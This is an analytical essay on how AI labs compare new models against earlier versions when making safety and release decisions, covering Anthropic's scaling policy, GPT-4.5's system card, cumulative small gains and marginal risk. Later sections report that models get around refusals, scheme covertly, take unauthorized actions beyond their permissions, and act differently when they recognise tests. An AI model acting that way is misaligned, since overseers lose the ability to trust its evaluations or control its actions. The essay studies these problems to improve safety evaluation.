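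Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* concluded that the model met neither criterion relative to Opus 4, which had come out less than three months earlier. Anthropic therefore didn't have to run new safety evaluations, but it ran automated ones anyway. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges and Opus 4 solved 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also kept the stricter safeguards it had already applied to Opus 4 as a precaution, so a mistake about a small gain would have mattered less.

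Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still uses a comparison between models. When Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. But the policy no longer has the fourfold rule, or any other measure of "significantly". Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, which does much of what the old six-month rule did.

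When triggered, the new rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis rather than run a fixed programme of tests. A public analysis in a system card is now also enough to reset the baseline for comparison, even if Anthropic left out its most demanding tests, whereas the old policy required a comprehensive assessment. A run of modest improvements, each with its own short analysis, might therefore never trigger the rule. How well the regular Risk Reports protect against this depends on how thorough they are.

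### Comparison as a reason for release

Labs also use comparisons to argue that a model is safe enough to release. In the February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reports that it found no "significant increase in safety risk compared to existing models". OpenAI describes GPT-4.5 as its largest model so far but not a frontier model, and says the model scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most tests of dangerous abilities.

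The conclusion about risk follows from those scores only if several assumptions hold, including that the existing models posed an acceptable risk. OpenAI's advisory group had rated GPT-4.5 "medium" risk overall, which does not mean harmless.

The comparison also assumes that OpenAI elicited GPT-4.5's abilities as fully as it had those of the older models. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, so a model that scored lower than another could still be the more capable one. Suppose GPT-4.5 scored 50% on some test and o1 scored 55%, but better elicitation would add 10 points for GPT-4.5 and only 2 for o1. GPT-4.5 would then be the stronger model, at 60% to 57%.

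It also matters which existing models OpenAI means. GPT-4.5 was less able than o1 on most tests, which is reassuring, but its refusals were much easier to get around. OpenAI finds GPT-4.5 "generally on par with GPT-4o" at refusing disallowed requests. On StrongReject, which tests resistance to prompts that try to get around refusals, GPT-4.5 scored 34%, close to GPT-4o's 37% but far below o1's 87%.

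That combination can be worse than o1's. Suppose one model can correctly answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions, and attackers get past its refusals 10% of the time. They then get a right answer about 6% of the time. Suppose a second model can answer only 50%, but attackers get past its refusals 60% of the time. They then get a right answer 30% of the time, so the weaker model is more useful to them. Being weaker than o1 was therefore not enough evidence that GPT-4.5 was safe, though this example doesn't show that it was dangerous.

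"Most" leaves some room as well. GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school hacking challenges, compared with 46% for o1 in o1's own card. (The two figures come from different cards, so the gap may not be real.)

Anthropic makes a tighter argument in the Sonnet 5 card. It concludes that Sonnet 5 hasn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research, because the model scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test in that area:

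| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (best speedup) | 372× | 285× | 431× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 4.78 | 5.80 | 4.51 |
| Speeding up language-model training | 51× | 26× | 70× |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 24.7 | 19.9 | 29.6 |
| Novel Compiler (pass rate) | 70.4% | 76.1% | 85.3% |

If Mythos 5 is below the threshold, and Sonnet 5 is no better than Mythos 5 at anything the threshold depends on, then Sonnet 5 must be below it too. Anthropic can make this argument without knowing where on these tests the threshold lies, which is useful because recent frontier models have passed the highest line on all but one of the tests. Anthropic no longer considers the suite critical for deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it can still use the scores to rank models.

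Anthropic based its claim about Mythos 5 on other evidence. It had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and it judged that Mythos 5 wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. If that judgement was wrong, the error carries over to its assessments of Sonnet 5 and every other model it clears by comparison with Mythos 5.

The claim about Sonnet 5 looks sound, since the differences between the models are large and all point the same way. The same reasoning could fail in other cases because Anthropic's threshold depends on cost as well as ability. A model crosses it if it can replace the research staff "at competitive costs", within a factor of five, so a smaller model could cross while a more capable but much more expensive one stayed below. The inference holds here because Anthropic had ruled out Mythos 5 on ability, not price.

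For novel biological weapons, the comparison is looser. Anthropic finds Sonnet 5 "broadly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8 and repeats its conclusion about that model. But Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under most conditions on a test of predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly. Anthropic had earlier reported that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. Each comparison may be reasonable, but a reader has to go back several system cards to find the model that Anthropic examined most closely.

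A lab that relies on a relative claim may also gather less of the evidence that could disprove it. Because Sonnet 5 didn't push the frontier, Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model), trials with people and a new staff survey. That is sensible if the automated comparison is right. But if Sonnet 5 had a dangerous ability that the automated tests don't cover, the skipped work was the most likely way to find it.

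### Small steps that add up

Suppose a lab releases five models in a row and tests each on the same 350 questions. They score about 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. The table gives each gain with its 95% margin of error, treating the scores as independent:

| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | – | – |
| Second | 45% | 5 ± 7.3 | 5 ± 7.3 |
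| Third | 50% | 5 ± 7.4 | 10 ± 7.3 |
| Fourth | 55% | 5 ± 7.4 | 15 ± 7.3 |
| Fifth | 60% | 5 ± 7.3 | 20 ± 7.3 |

At every release, the lab could truthfully report no statistically significant increase over its last model. But over the whole series, the models improved by 20 points, far more than chance could explain. If the lab had set a danger threshold at 58%, the fifth model would have crossed it.

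Part of the problem is that the test has too few questions. With this margin, it would detect a real 5-point gain only about a quarter of the time. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the margin. If the marks of neighbouring models had a correlation above about 0.55, each of the four steps would exceed its margin. But even a more precise test could miss smaller gains. With a margin of ±2, a lab could still release a series of models that each gained 1.5 points without any single step exceeding the margin.

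The lab has also put the burden of proof in the wrong place. "No significant increase" means that the data are compatible with no change, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. For the second model, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 12.3, so a lab that was unwilling to accept a gain of 10 points without further tests shouldn't have been reassured.

It is safer to check whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below the danger line. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as one option for studies of human uplift. If the interval overlaps the line, the developer would test more people. The same approach works for benchmarks. Small tests then make it harder for a lab to show that a model is below the line, because they produce wider intervals. To rule out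 a gain of more than 5 points between two models that actually score the same, a lab would need roughly 775 questions even with average luck, or fewer if it used paired differences.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Increases in risk can also add up across companies when each one measures its new model against models the others have already released. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, accept that such comparisons have some value for judging marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. But they argue that these comparisons should never be the only ones. Because investment is growing and more models come out each year, they warn, using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk".

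If a purely relative rule lets each release add up to 10% to the risk from the one before, ten releases could multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and twenty could multiply it by about 6.7. Real risk may grow more slowly because some releases will add nothing, but the rule would still allow this much growth.

Raman and colleagues worry most about open-weight models, which are free to download, because developers can't withdraw them the way they can withdraw a closed model. A developer that justifies an open release by pointing to an equally capable closed model makes permanent a risk that could have been reversed. If it points to its own last open release instead, every release makes the next one easier to defend, which Raman and colleagues call a "slippery slope" and bad risk management. They also note that many models without adequate safeguards are already available, so almost any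 new model will look acceptable compared with the worst of them.

An alternative to comparing model versions is to measure human uplift over standard tools such as internet search. That baseline changes more slowly, although search engines now include AI too.

A serious counterargument is that if people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents little harm and gives up whatever good the model would do. Anthropic goes further in its current policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This conclusion obviously serves Anthropic's interests, but it could still be true.

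A simple model shows how both sides can be right. Suppose each available model gives an attacker an independent 10% chance of getting the help they need. With *n* models, the chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

| Models available | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points |
| 5 | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 88% | 1.4 points |

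The developer of the twentieth model can say, correctly, that its release adds only 1.4 points. So can each of the other nineteen, because removing any one of them would lower the total by the same 1.4 points. Each company's marginal risk looks smaller as the world gets more dangerous. (Real models often fail in similar ways, so the total would rise more slowly than this, and the later models would add even less.)

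Marginal risk is a reasonable guide for one developer deciding about one release, if it takes its competitors' behaviour as given. But releasing a stronger model may push competitors to hurry, and marginal risk doesn't show whether the total risk from all developers is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry. It also scores all 12 companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a company doesn't state a limit on total risk, outsiders may get only a claim about relative risk.

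Anthropic limits its own use of the argument. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high but goes ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how that comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes this as a way for the company to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds.

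These checks are procedural, and Anthropic could satisfy all of them and still release the model. But they do require it to report the absolute risk, which a purely relative argument leaves out, alongside the marginal risk.

A comparison with competitors can also give a lab a reason for restraint. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a model that crosses the AI research threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

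### Comparison as a cheap alarm

The objections to relative claims apply much less when a lab uses a comparison only to decide what to test next. Raman and colleagues themselves recommend running quick public benchmarks first and bringing in expert red-teamers if the scores suggest dangerous potential.

When a lab uses a version comparison to decide whether a model needs further testing, it should set the trigger low and treat an uncertain result as a reason to investigate. A false alarm only leads to some extra testing, but a missed warning may lead to the release of a dangerous model. Staying below the trigger shouldn't count as evidence of safety. The rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy that "no further testing is necessary" was safe only as long as the automated tests would have detected the kind of improvement that mattered.

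A lab can catch small gains that add up across releases by comparing each new model with a fixed reference, such as a saved copy of the last fully tested model. By the third release in the invented series, the gain over the first model exceeds its margin, but the gain over the previous model never does. The lab should change the reference only after another full assessment, as Anthropic's old rule required.

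Anthropic's current policy also uses references that stay fixed when a company releases a new model, although they aren't saved models. To define the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers what expertise a team would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For AI research, it compares the pace of progress with the fastest extended pace it saw before AI contributed significantly.

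A fixed reference also has limits. The test may saturate, or the old model may stop working with new harnesses. The reference model's risk can also change while its score stays the same, for example if attackers find better ways to use it. A gain of 20 points over a safe model doesn't show that the new model is dangerous, so a lab still needs an absolute threshold, preferably with some room for error. Raman and colleagues suggest setting some limits at about halfway to the level of human experts. Models passed any such limit long ago on SecureBio's virology test, where Sonnet 5 scored twice the expert average, so a lab would need a harder test to apply the idea.

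Labs can change their thresholds as well as their baselines. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the old wording covered models that could significantly help threat actors in general, while the new wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise. He says the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and weakens the policy, while Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat of concern.

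Mowshowitz is right that the new threshold is harder to cross, because a model could speed up a weapons team considerably without replacing its rarest expert. Whichever wording drew the line in a better place, "has not crossed the threshold" may now refer to different standards in two system cards published a few months apart. Readers can check for such changes because Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its policy. A lab could make the comparison easier by applying the old wording to its new model once more before retiring that wording.

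### What capability scores leave out

Even a perfect measure of ability would cover only one part of the risk. For misuse, a rough formula is

expected harm = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × chance that they then succeed × harm per success

A capability gain between versions mainly affects the chance that someone who gets past the safeguards succeeds in misusing the model. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse an old model, 10% get past its safeguards, and 1% of those succeed. The expected number of successes is 1. A new model doubles the chance of success to 2% and is more popular, so 2,000 people try to misuse it, but only 2% get past its better safeguards. The expected number of successes falls to 0.8, although the model is more capable and has more users. If the safeguards had stayed the same, the expected number would have risen to 4.

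Raman and colleagues would be wary of the lower figure. They argued in February 2025 that attackers could get around almost all existing safeguards, or remove them with further training, and that some thresholds should therefore ignore safeguards. Protections have developed since, but the advice is still good for open-weight models, whose developers can't repair a safeguard after release. For a closed model, it makes sense to report the risk both with and without safeguards, since ignoring them would make a well-protected model look the same as an unprotected one.

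A model's own behaviour poses a separate risk, because a model may deceive its users or take unauthorized actions even if no one is trying to misuse it. Better test scores don't reliably come with better or worse behaviour. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Anthropic's recent Opus and Mythos models, and Anthropic also judged it less aligned, meaning that its conduct matches its developer's intentions less well. Anthropic still rates the resulting risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 was cleared on AI research on the grounds that a weaker model can't be over the threshold if a stronger one isn't, but that reasoning doesn't apply to behaviour.

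A model's behaviour can also look better or worse depending on which model it is compared with. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive conduct, found that GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 on tests of scheming, where a model covertly pursues a goal, and concluded that GPT-4.5 posed less risk of this kind than o1. But GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, so the same result is an increase when GPT-4o is the baseline.

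In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The decision seems to have been based on the model's behaviour in internal tests, where it hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. A higher capability score would not have been a reason to release it, because a more capable model can do more damage when it exceeds its permissions. According to TNW, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, tested in simulation without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, took unauthorized actions considerably more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

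Labs can compare versions on behaviour much as they do on ability, but models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Sonnet 5's output included remarks that it might be in a test much more often than earlier models' output did, although Anthropic found that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. If a new model behaves well partly because it recognizes the test, the comparison will overstate its improvement over the old one.

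The rate of bad behaviour also has to be multiplied by the amount of use. Suppose an old model oversteps its permissions in 1% of tasks and a new one in 0.5%. If customers trust the new model with ten times as many tasks, it will cause five times as many incidents.
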